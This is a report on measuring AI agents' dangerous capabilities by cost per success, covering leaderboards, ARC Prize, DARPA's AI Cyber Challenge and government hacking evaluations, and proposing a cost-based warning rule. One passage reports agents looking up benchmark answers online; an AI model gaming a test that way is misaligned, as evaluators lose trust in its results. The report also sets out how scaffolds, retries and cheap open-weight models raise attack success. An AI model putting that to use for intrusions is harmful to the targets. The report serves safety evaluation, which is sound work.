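The scale also doesn't show how much expertise a task requires. In the interview with Rein, the host, Daniel Filan, observed that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do it than other people take to multiply two two-digit numbers. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, to get closer to the number of actions a task requires. That is sensible for measuring how independently an agent can work, but it leaves out something important for assessing misuse, because a lack of skill often stops attackers. If an agent can do ten minutes of a rare specialist's work for a dollar, it makes that work available to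 many more people, even if its time horizon is short.

Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. METR reasonably treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand workers could split them. But a criminal group with a thousand poorly defended targets has this kind of job, and an agent with a one-hour horizon may be all it needs if each attempt is cheap.

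The usual success rates of 50% and 80% suit an employer better than an intruder. For the agent in the first example, with a 50% horizon of two hours, the logistic curve falls to 5% at a task length of about 61 hours. Someone who can retry cheaply might accept a 5% success rate, provided the agent sometimes solves the task in question. The results for GPT-5 show that tasks an agent never solves are common even near its 50% horizon.

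Some omissions make agents look more dangerous than they are. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program can score the result, there are no other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. An attack on a defended network differs on most of these points. AISI's simulated attacks also use undefended networks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. A horizon measured on tidy tasks is therefore probably too long for a well-guarded target, though it may be about right for a copied file of encrypted passwords, which no one can defend.

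The horizon measures how long a task takes human experts, not how long it takes the agent. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working four times as fast as an expert would need five hours for an intrusion that takes the expert 20 hours, spread over several working days. The agent could therefore start after the defenders go home and finish before they return.

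## Leaderboards that cap or report spending

Few agent leaderboards cap or report spending. Some of those that do let entrants spend as much as they like and list each entry's cost beside its score. Others set the same spending limit for everyone and rank by score alone. Reporting costs allows comparisons at many budgets if there are enough entries. A cap allows comparisons at only one budget, but it gives every entrant a reason to score as high as possible within that budget.

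### The frontier between cost and accuracy

The five leaderboard entries in this table are invented.

| Entry | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 |
| B | $0.50 | 26% | $1.92 |
| C | $1.00 | 24% | $4.17 |
| D | $2.10 | 60% | $3.50 |
| E | $20.00 | 62% | $32.26 |

A ranking by accuracy puts E first and A last. The cost–accuracy frontier, or Pareto frontier, consists of the entries for which no other entry is both cheaper and more accurate. B solves more tasks than C at half the price, so C is not on the frontier. Each of the other four is the best single choice at some budget. On a plot of accuracy against cost, the frontier rises steeply to D and then runs almost level to E, which costs nearly ten times as much as D and solves two percentage points more of the tasks.

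*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test that also compares each agent with mixes of two others, since anyone can mix two agents. Sending one task in five to D and the rest to A costs 50 cents per task on average and solves 28%. This beats B, which costs the same, so B drops off the stricter frontier. The stricter test suits a company with thousands of tasks, or a criminal group with thousands of targets. Someone with one target and 50 cents can't afford D and would still prefer B to a single run of A.

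A frontier also includes only the systems people entered. For example, nobody entered a system that tries A up to four times and checks each answer with a verifier. If a verifier were available and all the tasks were equally hard for A, this system would solve 59% of them for at most 40 cents per task, nearly matching D at a fifth of the price.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues retested three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their programs, reflected on their errors or explored several solutions. The researchers compared them with much simpler methods. One of these reran the model up to five times when its program failed the example tests, raising its randomness setting a little each time. None of the agents was significantly more accurate than this method. Two cost over 50% more, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Kapoor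 and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone can't identify progress, since anyone can raise it by retrying. They left open whether elaborate designs help on harder problems.

### Nine benchmarks with the costs attached

Kapoor and Stroebl later led a much larger project, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. One program ran all the agents and logged each one's token use and cost in dollars, and the researchers can update the prices and redraw the frontier.

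On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents per million input tokens, was on seven of the nine frontiers. Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million, was on one of the eight the researchers tested it for. They skipped the ninth test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Gemini did well partly because the researchers started each frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy. A frontier drawn that way always includes the entry with the lowest cost per success, even if that entry solves very few tasks.

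When the researchers measured cost in tokens, Opus 4.1 was on three of the eight frontiers. A price cut could therefore put an expensive model on the dollar frontier, and such cuts can be large. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen 80% since its release.

The choice of scaffold also made a large difference. When the same models were run in a specialised scaffold and a general one, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the general one was cheaper in 20 of 24. On one web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 cost $171 in a scaffold called SeeAct, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in one called Browser-Use and scored within two percentage points of GPT-5. Those runs differed in both model and scaffold, so they don't show how much the scaffold contributed. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a leaderboard with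 only one of the two would favour one company's models.

Turning up a model's reasoning setting brought no gain in 21 of 36 comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues found large gains, but they allowed millions of tokens per run, whereas the high setting in these comparisons gave the Claude models 4,096 tokens for reasoning.

The news site VentureBeat ran a smaller and more recent test, using models from late 2026. The testers planted five kinds of fault in a real program and gave each model three attempts at every kind, according to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*.

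| Model | Successes in 15 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

Ranking the models by cost per success exactly reverses their ranking by score. But three of DeepSeek's four successes were on the easiest fault, which every model fixed every time, so its cost of 25 cents per success mostly reflects an easy repair. When the cutoff was raised from 70 tool calls per attempt to 100, Opus 5.5 also reached ten successes, for about $33.

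### What a small computing budget bought

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, both caps and reports spending. It runs an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* values the contest's computing limit at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. At around the same time, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, and a scaffold that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 per puzzle. Across these three results, scores rose with cost over a 150-fold range, although the contest used a different set of hidden puzzles.

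The 2026 contest set a target of 85% within Kaggle's limits. Entries had to run without internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, and winners had to publish their code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model project, scored 91.25%. The best score under tight computing limits had nearly quadrupled in one year. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that 3,543 teams competed.

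A second contest used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must work out for itself. Entrants could use one machine with a high-end graphics processor, again offline. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team was leading in July with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python programs. On ARC Prize's own leaderboard, the much larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold. The two-point gap means little because the hidden games may differ, but it is remarkable that the scores are close.

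GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using OpenAI's own method of storing the model's reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the ARC Prize foundation used to report only standard results, and OpenAI objected when the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, which left that model with a score of 7.8%. The foundation now reports both kinds of result separately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of each kind of result for an earlier version of Astra.

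| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The provider's scaffold performed better and cost less at every level shown. More reasoning also lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. All six runs exceeded the $10,000 per-run spending limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

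An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as how many games it solves. The Decoder explains that an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1% of the credit for that level. This rule discourages blind trial and error, so a system with a poor ARC-AGI-3 score could still be effective in an attack where extra attempts cost almost nothing.

### What $135,000 a team bought

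The US defence research agency DARPA capped spending in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, each of the seven teams had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models. Their systems had to find and repair flaws in 53 software challenges over about 143 hours, with no human help. Teams could practise on smaller budgets beforehand. The first of three unscored rounds allowed $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for models, according to *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, the security company that later came second.

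Together, the teams spent only $359,000 of the $945,000 available to them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that $82,000 of the spending went on models. The remaining 77% paid for computing, including fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash.

For this money, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair. They found 77% of the planted flaws if there were 70, the total in DARPA's slides, or 86% if there were 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

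DARPA puts the cost per success at about $152 and compares it with bug bounties, which can run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too favourable because one flaw could produce several successes. More than one team could succeed on the same flaw, and a proof that it existed, a repair and an assessment of a bug report could each count as a success. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes, but there were 72 distinct flaws, which works out to about $5,000 per flaw. A single buyer would probably pay less than that, because they would not hire seven teams to search the same software.

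Theori came third on points but spent the least per flaw repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Theori spent roughly half as much on models as either of the top two teams. Theori relied mostly on language models, whereas the other two combined them with older techniques such as fuzzing.

### Whether a ranking would expose a cheap danger

ARC Prize's contest was in effect a search by thousands of teams for better system configurations. It produced systems that anyone can download and that a test of the leading commercial models would have missed. If the task had been breaking into computers rather than solving puzzles, the jump from 24% to 91% would have been an important warning. The Cyber Challenge came closer to a real danger, because finding a software flaw and proving it can be exploited is also the first half of an attack.

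However, entrants decide what to submit, and anyone with a cheap hacking agent has good reasons to keep it secret. Organisers also choose what to list. For its verified leaderboard, ARC Prize generally wants commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because such companies have more to lose by tuning a model to one benchmark. It has tested cheap models, including the one reported in its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, but small outside systems usually go on a community leaderboard that it doesn't verify. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes one such system, a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Its training used far too little compute to reach any training-compute threshold. The absence of cheap systems from a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that none work.

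Even a well-run leaderboard may exclude relevant scaffolds on purpose. ARC Prize leaves custom scaffolds out of its main ARC-AGI-3 ranking because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the skill of the engineers who built the scaffold. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an attacker would use whatever scaffold worked. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares scaffolds, but it had no computer-security benchmark at launch.

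Public tasks can cause the opposite mistake, making a cheap system look dangerous when it isn't. Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs and found eight cases on one benchmark where an agent had looked up the official answers online. They also discarded the results of a customer-service scaffold because its built-in examples included real test questions. In a more extreme case, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.86 out of 100 on a public set of research tasks for about 20 cents. The best system in the benchmark's own paper cost about $1,550 per run and scored lower. But Unizen's engine uses no language model, and the company built a separate mathematical solution for each task. Any rule that flagged cheap entries with high scores would flag this one, even though its score on public tasks gives no reason to think it could solve new tasks.

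The retail prices that ARC Prize uses may also mislead, because a provider can sell below cost to attract customers. An attacker benefits from the low price too, so the danger is real while the subsidy lasts. In the Cyber Challenge, credits covered the teams' use of models, which made it easier for them to try expensive ones.

Neither contest did much to reward low spending. A team that solved 85% of the puzzles for $5 would rank below one that solved 91% for $50. News coverage also focuses on the top scores. Faisal gives one sentence to a model with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score. That may be among the year's more interesting results for anyone concerned with low-cost systems.

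### A leaderboard designed to find risks

A leaderboard meant to find dangerous skills that AI agents can carry out cheaply would need separate rankings at several spending limits, perhaps $1, $10 and $100 per task, so that readers don't overlook a good $1 system because more expensive ones score higher. It would report tokens as well as dollars. Its organisers would also enter cheap models themselves. Whenever a new open-weight model came out, they could run it in the best scaffolds from the previous round, with and without retries, and pay outside teams to improve the most promising combinations.

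The tasks would have to stay hidden and change regularly. In 2024, most agent benchmarks lacked a suitable hidden set, according to *AI Agents That Matter*. ARC Prize has a useful check. It verifies an outside ARC-AGI-2 entry only if the scores on its public and hidden puzzles are within three percentage points of each other. But it publishes the result of a single run, which is too little evidence for an alarm about a rare success, so several runs per task would be better.

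The costs look manageable. Suppose the organisers test ten configurations on 50 hidden tasks, five times each. If every run spends its full limit, this costs $2,500 in the $1 ranking and $25,000 in the $10 ranking. Testing only the best two configurations at $100 adds $50,000, for a total of $77,500. That is about twice what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost, and less than a quarter of what the teams spent in the Cyber Challenge final. Dropping weak configurations early could reduce the total.

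Publishing the winners would be harder to justify. ARC Prize requires entrants to release their solutions before they receive official scores, which is harmless for puzzles and lets others build on the work. The Cyber Challenge's finalists also released their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these are much cheaper to run than Claude Mythos, so they could help many more businesses and software developers protect themselves. Attackers can also download them and leave out the part that writes repairs. The benefit to defenders probably justifies that release, but the case is weaker for a system built only to break in, because publishing it would give attackers a tested configuration and save them the cost of searching for one.

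The organisers could publish the score and the price but withhold the scaffold. They could share the details privately with the model's developer, the companies that host it and the people who maintain the vulnerable software. Outsiders would be unable to check the result, so an independent panel could rerun the winning system. Some risk would remain, because attackers who learned only that a $10 system can break in would know that it is worth paying to search for one. Secrecy might also put off researchers who enter contests to make their work known, so the prizes would probably have to be larger.

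## What equal-cost tests have found in computer security

Confirming the worry about cheap agent systems would require finding a low-cost configuration that can do real damage even though tests of its model suggested it couldn't. Several 2026 studies compare hacking agents by what they achieve for the money. Some of these agents run on open-weight models whose tokens cost a small fraction of a flagship model's.

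### Hacking and defence under a $2.10 cap

Kassianik and colleagues came closest to a clean equal-cost comparison. They ran every model in the same simple scaffold, which summarised the conversation whenever it filled 90% of what the model could read at once. For hacking, they used Cybench, a public set of 39 challenges from four competitions. Each model made 117 attempts, three per challenge, and any attempt that cost more than $2.10 counted as a failure.

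On Cybench, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 94.1%, compared with 86.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash and 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 failed seven attempts, and the researchers counted seven refusals, so it apparently solved every challenge it agreed to try. Cybench is therefore too easy to show how far ahead GPT-5.5 is.

V4 Flash has much cheaper tokens, but it used so many more of them that it saved no money. The study reports $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for V4 Flash and $3.18 for Opus 4.8. These figures seem to be about three times the actual cost per success, because they appear to divide the cost of all three passes through the challenges by the average number solved in one pass. If Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 covered only one pass of 39 attempts, each attempt would have cost $2.43, which is above the cap. Over all three passes, the average is 81 cents. If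 the total does cover all three, one success cost about 39 cents with GPT-5.5, 48 cents with V4 Flash and $1.06 with Opus 4.8.

The defensive test used 31 questions about two past intrusions into a fictional company. Agents searched the company's logs for the answers and lost points for using hints. The next table shows how the results changed with the budget. Its hacking figures for Opus 4.8 come from an earlier run, and its other figures differ from the headline results only by rounding.

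| Model | Hacking, $0.80 cap | Hacking, $2.10 cap | Defence, $0.80 cap | Defence, $2.10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |

Extra money helped Opus 4.8 and V4 Flash far more with hacking than with defence. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, partly because it had little left to gain on Cybench. The defensive cap also covers paid tools, and buying one website's ownership history for $1.29 exceeds an 80-cent cap, so some of GPT-5.5's defensive gain may come from the larger cap covering such purchases. A more direct test doubled V4 Flash's defensive cap to $4.20, and its score rose by less than one point.

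Opus 4.8 was the weakest of the three models at hacking but the best and cheapest at defence. Its defensive run cost $28.80 and took 603 tool calls. V4 Flash's run cost $43.50, took 4,450 calls and scored about 20 points lower.

Cheap models had the advantage in another defensive test. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, ran 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it. The open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 for about $2 in total, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for $50 and Grok 4.6 scored 0.71 for $28. A second run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, so the top models are roughly equal in quality. The saving is smaller compared with GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper closed model that scored 0.65 for at least $3.

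The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages and gives no credit for unfinished work. This penalizes cheap models that take many small steps. V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when Garg and colleagues relaxed the limit. Its whole run still cost only about $1, so a limit in dollars would have let it finish.

### Refusals, leaked answers and caps applied afterwards

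Refusals cost almost nothing, so a model that often refuses can have a misleadingly low cost per solved challenge. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 hacking attempts and solved the other 11, and its reported cost of 42 cents per solved challenge was the lowest in the study. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%. Other things may have changed in between, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna got worse over the same period. Still, who holds the account seems to matter as much as the budget. An intruder would have to pass OpenAI's check or choose a model that doesn't refuse.

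The tasks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. To check this for the defence tasks, the researchers asked the questions without giving the models any logs or tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, but Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. The researchers report no such check for Cybench, which is also public.

The researchers calculated the 80-cent results from completed runs, counting only what the agents did before reaching that cost. This is less of a problem than usual because the agents didn't know their dollar budget and so couldn't have planned around it.

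### Rankings that change between $1 and $10

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses larger budgets and harder tasks. Each agent gets up to $10 and 90 minutes for each of 615 tasks. It has to find a flaw in a real open-source program, show that the flaw crashes the program, and fix it without breaking anything else. The models are all closed, so the results don't cover open-weight ones, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the cap.

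| Model | $1 cap per task | $2 cap | $5 cap | $10 cap | No dollar cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | Not tested |

With $2 per task, Sonnet 4.5 solves more than twice as many tasks as Opus 4.5, a larger and more expensive model. With $10, Opus solves almost twice as many as Sonnet, which improves very little beyond $5. More than half of Opus's runs hit the $10 cap. The newer Opus 4.6 solved 37.9% of an enlarged set of 920 tasks with up to $10 for each, and 62.6% without a dollar cap.

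Under the same cap, Sonnet 4.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 5.4% with the OpenHands scaffold. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands reading whole files when searching for the relevant lines would have been enough, which uses up the budget early.

### Forty-five times cheaper on tasks both models can do

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its tests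 of models from most of 2025.

The models differ more in price than in ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at 28 cents. The same comparison for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 gives $15.17 and $6.12, so open-weight models are not all equally cheap. AISI doesn't explain whether a task's cost covers one attempt or all five. At the rate AISI paid in its network tests, 2.5 million tokens on Opus 4.5 would cost about $2, so $12.50 probably covers more than one attempt. This doesn't affect the ratio if AISI counted both models' costs the same way.

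Choosing only tasks that both models always solve simplifies the comparison, because no money is spent on failed attempts, but it excludes every task that the cheaper model sometimes fails. Suppose each attempt costs 28 cents with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, and that Opus always succeeds. The success rates here are invented.

| Task | V4-Pro's success rate | V4-Pro's cost per success | Opus 4.5's cost per success |
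|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | $0.28 | $12.50 |
| B | 10% | $2.80 | $12.50 |
| C | 2% | $14.00 | $12.50 |
| D | 0% | None at any price | $12.50 |

AISI's figure describes only tasks like A. V4-Pro is still cheaper on B, but only by a factor of four or five. Opus becomes cheaper when V4-Pro's success rate falls below about 2.2%. Selecting tasks like A therefore exaggerates the price gap, but the gap is large enough that V4-Pro is still cheaper on many tasks it usually fails, if the attacker can retry and can tell when an attempt has worked.

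### Where the cheap models stall

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps that mostly depend on one another. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a frontier model when it came out.

The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models. The $85 for one Opus run would buy 71 runs of V4-Pro. If 1% of V4-Pro runs succeeded, 71 runs would have about an even chance of including a success. AISI usually made ten runs per model, far too few to rule out a 1% success rate. Still, a rare complete success seems unlikely because V4-Pro's average progress was so poor, and restarting doesn't help an agent that gets stuck at the same step each time. AISI can't tell from the results whether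 the models stall because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

Kimi K3, the next big open-weight model, got further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the American government. This table compares the results with those in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April. All the runs had a limit of 100 million tokens and no dollar cap.

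| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February) | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April) | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest closed models in the joint test | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. About three months later, anyone could download Kimi K3, which had completed it once in ten runs. At that rate, Kimi K3 would need ten runs per success, compared with fewer than two for the strongest closed models, so it would be cheaper only if each run cost less than about a sixth or a seventh as much. That threshold is uncertain because, with only one success in ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be well below 1% or above 40%.

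Kimi K3 did worse in the other half of the assessment, which measured how far a model could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, which the strongest closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Lower token prices cannot make up for a success rate of zero, though 41 failures alone are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

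Long attacks bear out the earlier finding that newer models get more out of a large budget. In The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a chart of AISI's results shows older models levelling off early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 climb steeply after the first million tokens. AISI described the April version of Mythos Preview as still improving at 100 million. (By the slope test that McFadyen and colleagues used, Mythos Preview had levelled off by then, perhaps because they analysed different runs.)

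### A hardened network for $168

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

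All twelve runs succeeded, which puts the true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence, so failed runs account for hardly any of the cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50. At the median cost, the lone individual in the earlier example, with $100 per target, could not afford a break-in, but the criminal group with $500 easily could.

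A member of the public could not simply buy the tested setup, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which are on in the public versions. The network also had no security staff watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. However, according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

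The newer of these two OpenAI models was also cheaper to use. Lack of access, rather than price, keeps ordinary criminals from using the strongest model, and that obstacle will disappear if an open-weight model catches up. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British forecast that this may happen in 2027. Token prices will probably have fallen by then too.

### An open-weight model in a better scaffold

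All the open-weight results above come from fairly plain scaffolds. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold specifically for hacking and used it with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and the newer GLM-5.3. Their hardest benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them would cost about $128,000, so they tested their own systems on smaller sets picked by their security experts.

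The costs per success in this table are calculated from their figures. The last column assumes that the GLM systems would have failed every task they skipped, at the same average cost.

| System | Tasks tried | Solved | Average cost per task | Cost per success | Cost per success if every skipped task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, hacking scaffold | 225 | 79 | $4.80 | $14 | $53 |
| GLM-5.3, hacking scaffold | 485 | 157 | $20.91 | $65 | $116 |
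| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scaffold | 869 | 129 | $35.43 | $239 | $239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's scaffold | 869 | 293 | $147 | $436 | $436 |

The last column makes much of this comparison usable, even though handpicked tasks would normally make it worthless. Some doubt remains because failures tend to cost more than successes and the skipped tasks may be the hard ones. GLM-5.2 could still have ended up as expensive per success as GPT-5.5, but that would be surprising, because each of its 644 skipped tasks would have had to cost about $28, nearly six times its average.

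The new scaffold also fairly clearly helped. GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the full 869 tasks in Claude Code and 79 of 225 in the new scaffold, which would be twice as many even if it had failed all the rest. GLM-5.3 went from 130 to at least 157. Wang and colleagues allowed eight hours per task instead of six and don't give the cost of the Claude Code runs, so this is not strictly an equal-cost comparison. But extra spending doesn't seem to explain the gain. When they removed any one of four components from the scaffold, GLM-5.3 solved between 18 and 28 of 40 test tasks instead of 30, and the average cost rose by 22% to 85%.

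GPT-5.5 might improve just as much in a scaffold like this, but the comparison doesn't test that. Even without such a scaffold, the strongest closed models solve many more tasks (247 for Claude Mythos 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol), so someone who needs one particular exploit and has plenty of money would still prefer them. The cheap systems produce more exploits per dollar, which matters most to an attacker who can pick easy targets.

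### Did tests of the models miss this?

GLM-5.2 comes closest to being a cheap danger that model tests overlooked. AISI had already named it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, but its tests may have underestimated the model. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thought its results were probably slightly too low. The ExploitGym results suggest that, at least for exploits, AISI's results were more than slightly too low.

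The results for browser flaws are the hardest to reconcile. In the government assessment, Kimi K3 developed no complete exploit for any of 41 flaws in V8, and GLM-5.2 scored lower than Kimi K3. In the hacking scaffold, GLM-5.2 solved 23 of 30 ExploitGym tasks that involve V8. The two benchmarks use different tasks and may define success differently, and experts chose the 30 ExploitGym tasks. Even so, the government assessment gave little reason to expect GLM-5.2 to solve 23 of them. Running GLM-5.2 in both scaffolds on all 41 flaws, with the same dollar cap, would show how much of the difference comes from the scaffold.

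The evidence supports the claim that a standard test can understate a cheap model's hacking ability by half or more. It doesn't show that an evaluator wrongly cleared GLM-5.2 as safe. The studies don't compare the model with any developer's capability threshold, and closed models had already shown stronger versions of the same skills. The earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, which improved a hacking agent for under $36, doesn't allow that comparison either, because its tasks came from a school contest.

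### Little to go on outside computer security

AISI warns against using its comparison to draw conclusions about anything other than hacking. Equal-cost evidence is scarce for the other abilities that worry governments, such as an agent's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to copy itself to new computers and keep itself running there.

In biology, the price of tokens may be a small part of the problem, because every failed attempt to grow a pathogen also uses up materials and time. Most of the money for tests of how much a model helps novices goes to people and laboratories, so repeating them with ten models at four budgets would be very expensive. A cheap model that gives good advice could still matter a great deal, but the cost per success would have to include the laboratory work.

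Self-replication suits a budgeted test better because an agent that rents its own server has to pay for it, and a verifier can check whether the copy is running. The evaluator could give each configuration $50 and count how many are still running after a week.

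## Turning a cost result into a warning

A cost per success helps a regulator or a safety team only if they have agreed beforehand which figures should trigger action. The rule below is a proposal. Some of the laws, codes and company documents discussed in this section contain parts of such a rule, but none contains all of it.

### A proposed rule in four parts

The rule needs a harmful task, a minimum success rate r, a maximum cost L and a margin m for attackers who do better than the evaluator. The evaluator issues a warning about a configuration if

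success rate ≥ r and cost per success ≤ m × L.

The task should represent a real crime, and its description has to specify where the attacker starts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI, after the setup error in its Zero Energy test, plans to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. In this report's example, the agent starts inside a copy of a small company's network, without a password, and has to steal the customer database.

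The maximum cost depends on the attacker's resources, not on the price of AI. The lone individual in the earlier example has $100 per target, so L is $100.

Irregular recommends a margin but doesn't say how large it should be. An evaluator could set it by multiplying estimates of how much better an attacker's scaffold might be and how far prices might fall before the next test. A purpose-built scaffold at least doubled the number of exploits GLM-5.2 produced. If that halves the cost per success, and prices fall fivefold a year, an evaluator who tests every six months needs a margin of 2 × √5, or about 4.5. Rounding up to 5 sets the warning threshold at $500. The allowance for prices is probably generous, because a model's price often stays the same after release.

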